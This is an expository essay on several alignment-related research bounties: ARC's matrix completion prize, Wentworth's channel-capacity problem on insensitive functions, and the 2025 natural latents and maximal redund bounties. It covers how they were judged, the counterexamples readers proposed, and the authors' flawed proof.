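ARC closed the contest in *Matrix completion prize results*, which Christiano posted on 20 December 2023. Nobody had submitted a complete solution. ARC made three $500 awards, to Bagchi and Stavrianos for their analysis, to Elad Hazan for solving a related problem and pointing ARC to a paper, and to Shalev Ben-David for reducing the problem to calculating the gamma 2 norm. All three were partial credit at ARC's discretion, so nobody had tested the two-sided rule. Bagchi and Stavrianos had the beginnings of a case for a lower bound, and ARC suspected they were right, but the $5,000 required a proof.

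ARC concluded that the problems were hard and that it was probably not overlooking a simple solution. It guessed that an algorithm could achieve a polynomial dependence on ε, though even that seemed challenging. It also stopped expecting an estimate that is non-negative for every v, and would settle for one that is non-negative for a particular v once somebody supplies a proof for that v. This change had stronger support than a few months without a solution. ARC researcher Eric Neyman had proved that no fast estimator can meet a closely related requirement along with ARC's others unless the complexity classes P and PP are equal, which few computer scientists expect.

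Three weeks after the contest closed, Angell (2024), in *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems*, claimed algorithms of the weaker kind for both questions. The stated time for Question 1 is

Õ(min{nm/ε, m/ε^(3/2)}),

which looks like the looser target that ARC had set in the comments. However, ε means something different here. The algorithm assigns a number to each known entry and calculates a score f(y) from the resulting list y. A negative score proves that no PSD completion exists, and ε is the precision with which the algorithm can tell whether the lowest possible score is negative.

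The argument for Question 1 has a gap. For matrices with no completion, Angell bounds the running time by comparing the algorithm's progress with the list y with the lowest score. But by his formula, doubling every number in y doubles the score, so if any score is negative, there is no lowest score. Limiting the size of y might fix this, but the running time would need a new argument. The gap doesn't affect his algorithm for Question 2, where a completion always exists. However, both running times treat as constant a quantity that can grow with n.

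ARC is not known to have replied publicly to the paper or paid for it. It still appears to be an open problem whether an algorithm can meet ARC's original standard for either question.

### Guessing a function from partial views

In Wentworth's *$500 Bounty/Prize Problem: Channel Capacity Using "Insensitive" Functions*, Alice picks a function f that takes n bits and returns one bit. Nature then draws m inputs uniformly at random and, for each input, a random set of s positions. Bob sees the output for each input, but only the s input bits in the chosen positions, and tries to work out which function Alice picked.

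The capacity of this channel is the largest possible mutual information between Alice's function and everything Bob sees. Alice can influence the mutual information only through P[f], the probability with which she picks each function. The problem was to find the P[f] that maximizes it.

Suppose there are three input bits and Bob sees one of them. The XOR function returns 1 if an odd number of bits are 1, and the majority function returns 1 if at least two are. Four inputs fit what Bob sees, and the table shows how many of them make each function return 1.

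| Visible bit | XOR | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Under XOR, the visible bit has no bearing on the output. Seven other functions have the same counts, so Bob can't tell these eight apart, however many examples he sees. Only the majority function has the counts in the last column, so after enough examples Bob can be almost sure of it. Alice should therefore favour "insensitive" functions, for which a few missing bits don't erase all information about the output.

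Wentworth compared this to a parent teaching a baby the word "apple" by pointing at things. The parent and baby never see quite the same details, so the word has to refer to something they can both identify even when some details are missing.

He wanted solvers to characterise P[f] so that a person could understand which functions have the highest probability, how quickly the probability falls for functions further from those, what probability a typical function has, and whether any have zero. He would give no credit for a proof alone that a best P[f] exists and is unique, which he thought easy, or for a program that would need superexponential computation. The limit on computation rules out brute force, because ten input bits already allow more than 10³⁰⁸ functions.

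The deadline was the end of June. Wentworth might pay part or all of the prize for a solution to a variation on the problem, depending on how useful he judged it. If several answers qualified, he would divide the prize among them according to their usefulness.

### An answer that cleared the bar

The most complete answer, in *All of Joe Benton's Comments + Replies*, covers the limit in which m, the number of examples, becomes very large. Bob then sees every set of s positions many times, with every combination of bits in them. For each combination, he can learn only how many of the matching inputs make the function return 1. He can therefore identify only the class of functions that share the same counts.

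Alice transmits the most information if every class is equally likely. Benton then spread the probability of each class evenly over its members:

P[f] ∝ 1 / (number of functions with the same counts as f).

In the three-bit example, the majority function is the only member of its class, while XOR shares its class with seven other functions, so majority is eight times as probable as XOR.

Wentworth replied that the answer "clears the bar for at least some prize money to be paid out", and that the amount would depend on what else arrived by the deadline. He added that the answer would be stronger if it named one understandable function in each class, so that Alice could choose among those. Benton had said that his formula might not be feasible to compute and that he expected complications when m is finite.

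These complications arise even if Bob sees no input bits, a case that another commenter raised. Then only the number of possible inputs that make f return 1 matters. With three input bits, that number can take nine values, from 0 to 8, and by Benton's argument all nine are equally likely when m is very large. With a single example, though, Alice does best by choosing only between the function that always returns 0 and the one that always returns 1, because Bob then learns exactly which one she picked.

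Another comment addressed the question about zero probability. If Bob can't distinguish two functions, Alice can move all the probability from one to the other without losing capacity. Some functions can therefore get zero, whereas Benton's formula gives every function a positive probability. Both answers are correct because more than one P[f] achieves the capacity. Wentworth was mistaken if he thought uniqueness was easy to prove. In the three-bit example, XOR can have an eighth of its class's probability, all of it, or none. Wentworth's questions about which functions have the highest probability and which have none therefore have no single answer without a rule for breaking ties.

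Others tried to build good functions from error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can recover it even if some bits are lost. One of them explained that the attempt had failed because such codes rely on the sender transmitting only carefully chosen strings of bits. The inputs in Wentworth's problem are random, so Bob might decode different partial views of the same input differently. The commenter wasn't sure whether this was "a bug in the solution or a bug in the problem", since the real world isn't uniformly random. Another reader objected that a uniformly random image would almost never contain an apple.

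### Why a characterisation has no counterexample

ARC would have paid $5,000 for a correct algorithm even if its questions had turned out to be poor models of what it needed. But Wentworth had promised to judge answers by their usefulness, so doubt about whether his problem resembled learning a word also made it unclear what any answer was worth.

A request to characterise something also contains no claim to refute. One small case may show that a solver's proposed formula is wrong, but that doesn't settle the request. The closest thing to a negative answer would be a proof that no simple description of P[f] exists. Under ARC's rule, a negative answer was worth as much as a positive one, but Wentworth didn't mention negative answers in his announcement, so a solver could only hope that he would find such a proof useful.

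A correct characterisation can also nearly always be improved. After Benton's formula, one could reasonably ask for a representative of each class, a fast way to calculate the class sizes, or a version for finite m, and each would lead to further questions. Wentworth had to decide how much was enough, and his four questions were only a rough guide.

No announcement of the final awards is known. Benton was publicly assured of some money, but it is unclear what he or anyone else eventually received.

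## The natural latents bounty of April 2025: a conjecture with an unfixed constant

On 21 April 2025 Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell offered $500 for a proof of a conjecture from their own research. Unlike Wentworth's 2023 bounty, this one contained a claim that somebody could refute. They conjectured that whenever a certain kind of variable exists, a tidier kind also exists, with an error only somewhat larger. They did not specify how much larger the error could be.

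### Why they wanted the theorem

Two people who have watched the same loaded die for a year might make identical predictions about it but describe it differently. One might think about the probability of a six, and the other about the position of a lead weight inside the die. Both are latent variables, which are unobserved quantities in a model that explain observations. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give conditions under which one such observer can guarantee that their latents are a function of the other's. They call a variable that meets these conditions a natural latent.

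An earlier version of that paper allowed latents that contain random noise. The translation from one observer's latents to the other's could then be partly random too, which the authors thought led to the messiest and least convincing parts of the paper. Almost every theorem had to assume that the two observers' latents interact only through the environment. Latents with almost no noise would not need this assumption, but many realistic models don't have such latents, and the authors worried about "assuming our way out of reality". If their conjecture was true, they could simplify the paper without losing generality.

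### Two definitions and a die

Suppose somebody rolls a badly made die in two batches of 500 rolls, X₁ and X₂. We record only whether each roll is a six, so there is a single unknown number, the die's probability q of rolling a six. We assume that every q from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the rolls.

A natural latent, written Λ, has to satisfy two requirements. Mediation means that for somebody who knows Λ, neither batch reveals anything more about the other. Redundancy means that either batch alone reveals as much about Λ as both do together. The stochastic kind comes from the post *Natural Latents: The Math*. In terms of conditional mutual information, Λ is a stochastic natural latent with error ε if

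I(X₁;X₂|Λ) ≤ ε, I(Λ;X₂|X₁) ≤ ε and I(Λ;X₁|X₂) ≤ ε.

The bounty announcement wrote the same three conditions as KL divergences. The first, for example, compares the true joint probabilities with P[Λ]P[X₁|Λ]P[X₂|Λ].

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, a later post, keeps the mediation condition and replaces the other two with conditional entropies. Λ is a deterministic natural latent with error ε if

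I(X₁;X₂|Λ) ≤ ε, H(Λ|X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ|X₂) ≤ ε.

I(Λ;X₂|X₁) is the part of H(Λ|X₁) that learning X₂ would remove, so it can't be larger. Every deterministic natural latent is therefore also a stochastic one. The reverse is false, because appending an unrelated fair coin toss to Λ leaves the stochastic errors the same but raises both conditional entropies by one bit.

Here are five candidates for Λ in the die example, with approximate errors in bits. By symmetry, each candidate has the same redundancy error for both batches.

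| Candidate for Λ | Mediation error | Stochastic redundancy error | Deterministic redundancy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact value of q | 0 | 0.5 | no limit |
| Which sixteenth of the range from 0 to 1 contains q | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Whether q is above ½ | 2.5 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| A constant | 3.4 | 0 | 0 |
| The total number of sixes in both batches | 4.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

The exact q mediates perfectly, but its redundancy error stays near half a bit however long the batches are. *approximate natural latents have exact prices*, a 2026 post, explains why. The second batch doubles the sample, which halves the variance of an estimate of q and so reduces uncertainty about q by half a bit. The deterministic error has no limit because 500 rolls give almost no information about the later digits of q, so each further binary digit adds nearly a whole bit of uncertainty.

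The total number of sixes fails for a reason that *Natural Latents: The Math* warns about. The total is a deterministic function of both batches, but its last few digits depend heavily on each of them. Anyone who knows the total and the first batch can work out exactly how many sixes the second contains. Dividing the range into sixteenths discards the last few digits. The largest error is then about 0.7 bits, a little over twice the 0.3 bits that the same latent has under the looser definition.

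The deterministic definition makes translation between observers easy to prove. Suppose that Λ has a mediation error of at most ε, and that another variable, Λ′, has a conditional entropy of at most ε given either batch. Then

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁), and
I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₂),

so H(Λ′|Λ) is at most 3ε. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* compares Λ to a pipe between X₁ and X₂. Anything that an observer could learn from either end must have gone through the pipe, so it is also possible to learn it from the pipe. If two observers each use a deterministic natural latent, each latent nearly determines the other, and they have the same concept under different names.

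### The proof when there is no error

The conjecture has a short proof when ε is zero. Suppose a box holds two dice, one numbered only with 1, 3 and 5 and the other only with 2, 4 and 6. Someone picks a die at random and rolls it twice. X₁ and X₂ are now single rolls. Let Λ be any stochastic natural latent with no error, such as the choice of die together with an unrelated coin toss.

Because the redundancy errors are zero, P[Λ|x₁] = P[Λ|x₁,x₂] = P[Λ|x₂] for every pair of results that can occur. We can draw a line between a value of X₁ and a value of X₂ whenever they can occur together. Values connected by one or more lines give the same probabilities for Λ. Each connected group is a block. This example has two blocks, the odd results and the even ones.

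Either roll alone determines the block, so the block label has zero conditional entropy given X₁ and given X₂. It remains to show that the label mediates between X₁ and X₂. Within a block, the pair (X₁, X₂) is independent of Λ. Let λ be any value of Λ that can occur with that block. It can't also occur with another block, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given λ and could then land in different blocks, which is impossible. So X₁ and X₂ are independent within the block given Λ = λ. Since conditioning on λ doesn't change their distribution within the block, they are also independent given the block label alone. The block label is therefore a deterministic natural latent with no error, and it contains none of the noise that Λ may have had.

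### What a small error does to the proof

Now suppose that somebody misreads the second roll in one pair in a hundred, so that an odd result appears next to an even one. Every value of X₁ can then occur with every value of X₂, so the lines connect all the values into a single block. The label is now a constant, and the mediation error rises from zero to 0.92 bits.

The repair is easy in this case because whether the first roll is odd or even still mediates exactly, and it has a conditional entropy of only 0.08 bits given the second roll. But the 1,000 rolls of the loaded die have no obvious place for a boundary. One more six in a batch barely changes the probabilities for q, though going from 100 sixes to 500 changes them completely. The sixteenths in the table work because most batches don't fall near a boundary. A general proof has to find suitable boundaries for every distribution, including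 ones with no natural ordering.

One reader proposed doing this by dropping digits, using 32 coins with different biases and five-digit binary labels. The reader first thought the leading digit alone would be a deterministic natural latent. The reply was that it would satisfy the redundancy conditions but not mediation, like the third candidate in the table. Dropping more digits improves redundancy and worsens mediation, and an entrant would have to show that some cut-off always keeps both errors small. The authors considered this one of the best approaches.

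Another reader got stuck on a much smaller case: two tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability k or 1 − k. With k = 0.1, this is the box of coins used to introduce mutual information. Naming the pair of coins leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty after one toss, while a constant has a mediation error of 0.32, so the constant is the better deterministic latent. With k = 0.05, the figures are 0.29 and 0.55, so naming the pair is better. The reader could not find a general recipe that switches from one latent to the other at the right point, which is about k = 0.08.

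The authors' advice was not always right. When a reader planned to build the new latent directly from the observations, one author advised building it from Λ instead, arguing that a deterministic function of X₁ and X₂ would introduce zero probabilities and make the KL divergences infinite. Readers answered that the relevant zeros occur only for events that never happen, so they contribute nothing. The author later agreed and decided that functions of the observations were probably the right approach. Hints from a judge can save entrants time, as they could in ARC's contest, but a mistaken hint can turn people away from a promising method.

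A constant or a copy of either observed variable can always serve as a deterministic latent. Alfred and Jeremy point out in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that the best deterministic error therefore never exceeds the smallest of I(X₁;X₂), H(X₁|X₂) and H(X₂|X₁). Unfortunately, the stochastic error can be far below that minimum, so these three latents are not enough to prove the conjecture. A commenter on their post gave the example of two random strings of 2k bits that share their first k bits and are otherwise independent. All three quantities equal k bits, but the shared half is a natural latent with no error.

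### What the $500 was for

The bounty was for a proof that a stochastic natural latent with error ε implies a deterministic one with error "roughly ε". The people offering it said that 2ε or 3ε would be fine and that a much larger bound might be "a judgement call on our part".

Let C be the factor by which the error grows. The conjecture is only interesting if one C works for every distribution. If C could depend on the distribution, an entrant could nearly always take a constant latent, divide its error by ε and use the result as C. When a reader asked a similar question, the answer was that the problem becomes trivial once the permitted error can grow with the size of the system. The terms did not specify which values of C would earn the bounty.

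The die shows how much the size of C matters. The sixteenths have a stochastic error of about 0.3 bits, so C = 3 would guarantee a deterministic latent with errors of at most about 0.9 bits, which rules out the constant latent and the leading digit. C = 20 would only limit the errors to about 6 bits, which the constant latent already achieves. For two large volumes of gas, whose temperature and pressure form a natural latent with a tiny error, even C = 1,000 might be good enough. Like Dev with his bound of 4n, somebody with a proof of C = 20 would have had to ask what the authors planned to use it for.

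Three other terms narrowed the target:

- The authors were "probably not interested" in bounds that don't shrink to zero along with ε, though they might make an exception if the cost became negligible when shared among many systems.
- The bound had to hold for every ε, however large. An approximation for small ε would count only if the entrant proved that it applied everywhere.
- The proof needed roughly the rigour of the authors' earlier posts, and could make similar assumptions.

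The last of these is a better guide than Ana's appeal to a schoolteacher, because entrants could read the posts and see how much detail they contain. The first left a gap, because a bound of √ε also shrinks to zero. When ε is 0.0001, √ε is a hundred times larger than ε, and the factor keeps growing as ε falls, so no fixed C keeps √ε below C times ε. The authors probably would not have called this bound "roughly ε", but their terms did not exclude it.

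Wentworth and Lorell said they might pay part of the prize for a counterexample, but that this was "much more of a judgement call" and would depend on how completely the example ruled out similar conjectures. ARC had promised the same $5,000 whether the answer was yes or no. Wentworth and Lorell had a reason to offer less for a counterexample, since a distribution that refutes the conjecture for C = 3 may not refute it for C = 4, which would probably have served them nearly as well. Ruling out every constant would have required a family of distributions for which the necessary C grows without limit.

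### A candidate counterexample from four bits

The most substantial attempt at a refutation appeared in the comments. It uses the XOR function, written ⊕, which for two bits is 1 when they differ. Y is a fair coin toss. X is 1 with probability p. With probability r, Z is a copy of X, and otherwise it is a fresh draw that is 1 with probability p. The two observed variables are

A = X⊕Y and B = Y⊕Z.

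With p = 0.9, A and B are each the opposite of Y 90% of the time. If r were zero, this would be the box of coins example with the variables renamed. The commenter set r = 0.44, so B is more likely to equal Y when A does. B then adds less information about Y once A is known, and the stochastic redundancy error of Y falls from 0.21 bits to 0.091.

The commenter took Λ = Y as the stochastic latent and wrote that A and B were perfectly independent given Y. Another reader pointed out that they are not. Z is sometimes a copy of X, so A is evidence about B even given Y. The commenter admitted the mistake about two weeks later. The commenter had used AI models to write code for the numbers, and two models had produced the same results, but the false claim was their own, left over from an earlier version of the example.

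The correction did not change the conclusion. The mediation error I(A;B|Y) is 0.089 bits, just below the redundancy error of 0.091, so the largest of the three errors is still 0.091 and ε is unchanged. The commenter wrote new code by hand and listed seven possible deterministic latents, in addition to the constant from the first version. Their errors in bits are listed below, along with those of a later candidate, A∧B, which is 1 only when A and B are both 1.

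| Latent | Mediation error | Larger conditional entropy | Worst error divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 0.089 | 0.469 | 5.1 |
| X⊕Y⊕Z | 0.089 | 0.469 | 5.1 |
| A or B | 0 | 0.472 | 5.2 |
| Constant | 0.528 | 0 | 5.8 |
| X or Z | 0.620 | 0.469 | 6.8 |
| A⊕B | 1 | 0.472 | 11.0 |
| A∧B | 0.007 | 0.236 | 2.6 |

Every latent on the original list has an error above 5ε. The commenter said they had not thought much about proving that no other latent does better. A later comment then proposed A∧B, which has an error of about 2.5ε. It works because A∧B must be 0 when A = 0, so an observer who sees only A is uncertain about its value only half the time.

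That comment also reported that other distributions over X, Y and Z with ratios above 5 were easy to find, even with A∧B and A∨B (1 when at least one of A and B is 1) among the candidates. The method was a hill-climb, in which a program starts from random distributions and keeps the changes that raise the ratio. The comment recommended examples of this form as a first test for any attempted proof of the conjecture. Most of the discussion had been about rounding Λ to fewer values, but in these examples Λ is a single bit with nothing to round, so a proof would have to rely on something other than rounding.

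### How much the example counted for

The XOR example is harder to judge than Carla's n = 0, because it refutes a given C only if every deterministic latent has an error above Cε. The table covers nine of them. Latents can have any number of values and may contain a little noise, so a list that looks complete can easily omit the best one, as the first list did.

The ratios also depend on how one counts the errors. The announcement compared the largest of the three errors. Adding all three instead gives Y a total stochastic error of 0.271 bits and a copy of A a total deterministic error of 0.472 bits, only 1.7 times as much. Alfred and Jeremy used totals in their January 2026 search for the worst case, comparing the best stochastic latent with the best deterministic one for each distribution. The largest ratio they found was about 1.82 when both observed variables had two values. With three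 values each, the worst reliable results clustered around 1.79.

Their figure of 1.82 is compatible with ratios above 5 in the comments. Three errors of at most ε add up to at most 3ε, so a factor of 1.82 on the total still permits a single error of nearly 5.5ε. The first commenter had expected a little more fiddling to produce ratios of 10 or more, and had suggested adding more bits to A and B. If 1.82 is the maximum for two-valued observations, A and B would need more values to reach those ratios. Alfred and Jeremy's searches were numerical, and they warned that with larger variables their optimiser often got stuck on suboptimal solutions.

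Under the posted terms, the XOR example would probably have earned little or nothing. With A∧B available, its known ratio is 2.6, within the 3ε that the authors had said would be fine. A proof that one of the later distributions needs a factor above 5 would have been worth more, since it would have ruled out the 2ε and 3ε versions. But it would have left C = 6 open, and the authors had tied payment to ending hope of proving anything similar. The terms don't make clear whether they would have paid $250, $50 or nothing for it.

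Neither Wentworth nor Lorell appears to have publicly judged the example. They closed the bounty in August 2025 with their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, which later turned out to contain an invalid step. Nobody could rule out a family of distributions with ever larger ratios until Lorell published a machine-checked theorem in August 2026.

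## The maximal redund bounty of May 2025: a counterexample to the wording

On 6 May 2025, two weeks after announcing the natural latents bounty, Wentworth and Lorell offered another $500 for a stronger conjecture. The conjecture was that any two variables have a largest piece of shared information, which contains nearly everything in every other piece. A good enough proof would also settle the April problem and earn $1,000 in total. A reader described a counterexample in the comments on the announcement, *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* (2025), but left one step unproved. That step turns out to be true, so the conjecture is false as written.

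### One variable that covers all the others

A redund over X₁ and X₂ is a variable that meets the redundancy requirement for a stochastic natural latent but doesn't have to mediate. Γ is a redund with error ε if

I(Γ;X₁|X₂) ≤ ε and I(Γ;X₂|X₁) ≤ ε.

If two newspapers both print the football results and the weather forecast, the results are a redund and so is the forecast. A maximal redund would have to contain both. Write X for the pair (X₁, X₂) and Ω for the maximal redund. The conjecture asks for three things:

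- **Redundancy.** Ω is itself a redund, so I(Ω;X₁|X₂) and I(Ω;X₂|X₁) are small.
- **Coverage.** For every redund Γ with error at most ε, I(X;Γ|Ω) is small. Somebody who knows Ω learns almost nothing more about Γ from the observations.
- **Determinism.** H(Ω|X) is small, so the two observations together nearly fix the value of Ω.

The authors drew these conditions as diagrams, and the middle one confused one reader, who checked the order of the quantifiers. The order matters here, as it does in Ana's notice. For every X₁ and X₂ there must exist an Ω such that, for every Γ, Ω covers Γ. Ω can depend on the observed variables, but the same Ω has to cover every redund.

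When every error is zero, Ω can be the block label from the April proof, which identifies the connected group of values that the observations fall in. An exact redund has the same probabilities given any value in a block, so the label contains all the information that X has about the redund. Either observation alone determines the label, so the other two conditions hold too. With the box of biased coins, all four outcomes are possible, so there is only one block. The label is then constant, which is enough because no exact redund carries any information about those coins.

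The same reader suggested a simpler construction, letting Ω be the list of all the redunds. The authors agreed that this was a natural starting point and that it worked in the exact case. In the approximate case, though, the list has much more entropy given X than any single redund. If each redund contains 0.01 bits of unrelated noise, a list of a thousand can contain 10 bits. The redundancy errors can add up in the same way, and a pair of variables can have any number of redunds.

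### What "approximately deterministic" meant

A note to "bounty hunters" in the comments explained the determinism condition because the same question had come up twice. An approximately deterministic function of X can have some entropy once X is known, but very little. For example, if X is a coin toss, a variable that matches X 99 times in 100 has about 0.08 bits of entropy given X, so it would qualify if 0.08 bits were small enough.

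The notation made this easy to misread. The authors sometimes wrote the variable as F(X), which usually means an ordinary function. Such a function has no entropy given its input, so on that reading the condition would hold automatically. A further comment explained that F could be a stochastic function, meaning that its output can be partly random. This was a clarification rather than problem drift, because the announcement already contained the inequality for H(Ω|X), and anyone who had relied on that formula would have lost nothing.

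### Sharing a prize

Most of the terms matched those of April, including the assurance that errors of 2ε or 3ε would be good enough.

The May conjecture implies the April one by a short calculation. Suppose Λ is a stochastic natural latent with error ε. Λ is a redund, so Ω covers it. The mediation error of Ω is then at most the sum of Λ's mediation error and Ω's own errors in coverage, redundancy and determinism. This sum is 7ε if each of Ω's errors is 2ε, and 10ε if each is 3ε. An answer that clearly earned the May prize might therefore have needed a tighter argument to earn the April one. The authors allowed for this by promising the additional $500 only if the bounds were "sufficiently reasonable".

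Under a new term, if someone posted major intermediate steps that were "load-bearing for an eventual solution", the authors might divide the money according to their view of each person's contribution. This gives entrants only somewhat less reason to hide a useful lemma from their rivals, because the authors didn't commit to sharing the prize, and a lemma would earn nothing unless somebody completed the proof. The authors also didn't say whether someone who supplied half of a counterexample could share the payment for it.

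As in April, they might pay part of the bounty for a counterexample, depending on how thoroughly it "kills hope of any theorem vaguely along the lines intended".

One reader found the offer attractive because the problem needed little background and few people seemed to have tried it. The reader asked how hard the authors had worked on it and how difficult they expected it to be, but also listed reasons not to answer, such as the risk of discouraging people. The reply explained why the theorem mattered but not how much effort had gone into it.

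### A hundred noisy copies

The reader who found the counterexample was at first pessimistic because they thought information theorists had long struggled to generalise the block label, an old object in their field whose entropy is called the Gács–Körner common information. The reader proposed a numerical test in which a program would generate many kinds of variables, train an Ω for each, and then train rival redunds to look for any that Ω failed to account for. In a follow-up, they wrote that they had found a counterexample to "the exact formulation", but warned that it might be flawed.

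Let X₁ be a fair coin toss and let X₂ be a copy of it that is wrong one time in a hundred (a binary symmetric channel). Let the allowance ε equal the uncertainty that X₂ leaves about X₁, which is 0.081 bits. X₁ is then itself a redund. The reader called the shared information in such a pair "toxic", because a variable can't contain it without also containing some information that only one of the pair has.

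Now take 100 independent pairs of this kind. The first observed variable is the list of all 100 original tosses, and the second is the list of all 100 copies. Each original toss is still a redund with an error of 0.081 bits, since the other 99 pairs have no bearing on it. Ω has to cover every one of them. Here is how four candidates do, in bits:

| Candidate for Ω | Larger redundancy error | Most it misses about any one toss |
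|---|---|---|
| All 100 original tosses | 8.1 | 0 |
| For each pair, whether both sides are heads | 4.0 | 0.04 |
| One original toss | 0.08 | 1 |
| A constant | 0 | 1 |

A factor of 3 would allow at most 0.24 in each column. The candidates that cover the tosses exceed this limit many times over in the first column, and the others exceed it in the second. Adding more pairs makes the first two candidates worse without bound, while ε stays the same.

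Four failures don't rule out that some other Ω might work. The reader acknowledged that somebody still had to prove the tradeoff for every possible variable. The proof would have to show that reducing the information only one side has also loses shared information, at a rate that doesn't shrink to zero as the number of pairs grows. The reader thought this was intuitively obvious but tedious to prove, and gave it low priority. They linked to an attempted proof by OpenAI's o3 model but had not verified it.

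The step can be proved in two parts. Write A₁ and A₂ for the two lists, and X₁ʲ and X₂ʲ for the two sides of pair j. Because the pairs are independent,

I(Ω;A₁|A₂) ≥ Σ I(Ω;X₁ʲ|X₂ʲ),

where the sum runs over all the pairs, and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. An Ω can't save anything by treating the pairs together.

It remains to show that each pair adds a positive amount of error. Ω's two redundancy errors on a pair can't both be zero. If they were, Ω would have to be independent of the pair, because all four outcomes are possible and so form a single block. Ω would then miss the whole bit about the original toss, but it may miss at most 0.24 bits. The errors also can't both come arbitrarily close to zero, because it is enough to consider variables with a fixed, finite number of values, and some Ω among those achieves the lowest error. That error is a positive number c, so n pairs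 add at least nc in total, which exceeds any fixed multiple of ε for a large enough n.

Cloning alone cannot refute a factor of 13. A constant misses one bit about each toss, which is about 12 times the allowance of 0.081, so a factor of 13 would cover the missed bits for all the tosses. More accurate copies refute that factor. If they are wrong one time in a thousand, a missed bit is 88 times the allowance. Choosing a low enough error rate and then taking enough pairs refutes any proposed factor, which the XOR example in the April comments did not do.

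### A string that is sometimes erased

In a later comment on the bounty, Grisha Pochuev gave another counterexample and asked how the authors would assess it under their counterexample clause. X₁ is a random string of n bits, and X₂ is an exact copy that is entirely erased with probability ε. Each bit of the string is a redund with error ε. Pochuev argued that Ω must retain information about all n bits, even when the copy is erased, and that this forces an error of order nε.

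The comment's summary needs a qualification, because making the string longer isn't enough. Let Ω be X₂ itself. By the definition of a redund, Ω covers every redund with an error of at most ε. Given X₁, the only uncertainty about Ω is whether the erasure happened. When ε is 0.01, that uncertainty is 0.081 bits, or about 8ε, however long the string is.

Pochuev's conclusion that no constant works is still correct if ε also shrinks. An Ω with small errors must identify almost every bit in normal cases, but contain very little information about a long string when the copy is erased. Someone who knows the string can therefore usually tell from Ω whether the copy was erased. This adds roughly ε log₂(1/ε) to the error, and the ratio of this amount to ε grows without limit as ε falls. For the copy X₂, the ratio is about 8 when ε is one hundredth and 21 when it is one millionth.

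### What the counterexamples leave standing

Carla refuted Ana's conjecture with a case Ana never meant to include. Wentworth and Lorell, by contrast, deliberately asked for an Ω that "always" exists, over any two variables, with errors of small multiples of ε. The counterexamples refute that claim for every multiple. The purpose behind it may survive, since they wanted the theorem mainly for variables that have natural latents.

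Any natural latent covers the redunds almost automatically. If its error is η and its random part is unrelated to that of Γ, then X reveals at most η + 2ε more about Γ once the latent is known. If the hundred pairs had a good natural latent, it would have appeared in the table, so they have none. The April conjecture doesn't cover variables without one, so neither counterexample affects it. Lorell's 2026 theorem also implies that a nearly deterministic maximal redund exists whenever a good enough natural latent does, though with a large constant.

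Whether this should reduce the payment depends on which theorem the authors wanted. If they wanted a tool that works for all variables, the cloned pairs rule it out, and the counterexample is worth a substantial part of the prize. If they only wanted a route to the April result, the counterexample matters much less. The phrase "vaguely along the lines intended" allows either reading.

### An allowance that grows

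The reader who proposed the cloned pairs also suggested a repair, in which the error allowed for Ω grows with the amount of information it shares. A variable that collects 100 tosses is no less pure than a single toss, because it contains 100 times as much shared information. Their tentative measure of that amount equals the smaller of I(Ω;X₁) and I(Ω;X₂). For the list of all 100 tosses, the measure is 91.9 bits and the error is 8.1 bits. The ratio is the same as for one toss, so the list would pass.

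More generally, they suggested judging every redund by the fraction of its entropy that is shared. This would change which variables Ω has to cover. Suppose both observers know the same 90 bits and the first also knows 1,000 private ones. A redund could consist of the 90 shared bits and any 10 of the private bits, and be 90 percent shared. An Ω that included all the private bits, to cover every such redund, would be only about 8 percent shared. The sensible Ω is the 90 shared bits, but it misses 10 bits of each such redund, so the coverage condition would have to be proportional too.

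A proportional allowance also weakens the link to the April bounty. The calculation that turned Ω into a deterministic natural latent adds Ω's redundancy error to the result, so a redundancy error of 8.1 bits would give a bound above 8 bits, even if ε were tiny. A proof of the repaired conjecture might be interesting in itself, but it wouldn't automatically earn the other $500.

The reader guessed that the problem should instead be restricted to variables with a suitable structure, such as sparse hierarchical graphs, in which each variable depends directly on only a few others. They expected such variables to occur in the physical world. The restriction would keep the allowance fixed, but someone would have to define the permitted structure before anyone could judge a proof.

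Wentworth and Lorell are not known to have replied to either counterexample, paid for one or adopted a repair. An edit in August 2025 reduced the total on offer to $500 because they had claimed the April bounty themselves, but left the conjecture unchanged. A year later, a reader asked Lorell two questions and got an answer to only one. The unanswered question was whether there had been any progress on redunds, including a rephrasing of the conjecture. The announcement still offers $500 for a proof that such an Ω always exists, and its main text doesn't warn entrants about the counterexamples in the comments.

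## August to October 2025: the authors claim their own bounty and the proof fails

On 21 August 2025, four months after announcing the natural latents bounty, Wentworth and Lorell posted a lemma about replacing one latent with another. The next day they used it to prove their conjecture with C = 9, closed the bounty and claimed the money themselves. The lemma was false, but nobody pointed this out until mid-October.

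### The August proof

The lemma appeared in Wentworth and Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). Suppose Λ is a redund with error ε, so that either observed variable, X₁ or X₂, alone reveals nearly everything about Λ that both reveal together. Resampling replaces Λ with Λ′, drawn from the distribution of Λ given X₂. The draw ignores X₁, so one redundancy error, I(Λ′;X₁|X₂), is zero. Wentworth and Lorell claimed that the other, I(Λ′;X₂|X₁), is at most 9ε.

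A reader's everyday example makes the rest of the proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* easier to follow. In the example, Λ is the temperature of a bathroom, X₁ is whether you have goose pimples, and X₂ is whether the mirror is foggy. Another reader pointed out that the example works only if the mirror and your skin change at about the same temperature.

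Resampling means drawing a new temperature from those that are plausible given the mirror's state. One redundancy error is now zero, and the lemma limits the other to 9ε. The three conditions for a stochastic natural latent are symmetric in Λ, X₁ and X₂, so the authors could apply the lemma again with the variables' roles exchanged, which limited the mediation error to 9ε too.

The next step is to find a latent that is at least as good as Λ′ on all three errors and is Pareto-minimal, meaning that reducing any one of its errors would increase another. The authors showed with calculus that if two values of such a latent can occur with the same value of X₂, they lead to identical predictions about X₁, so merging them does no harm.

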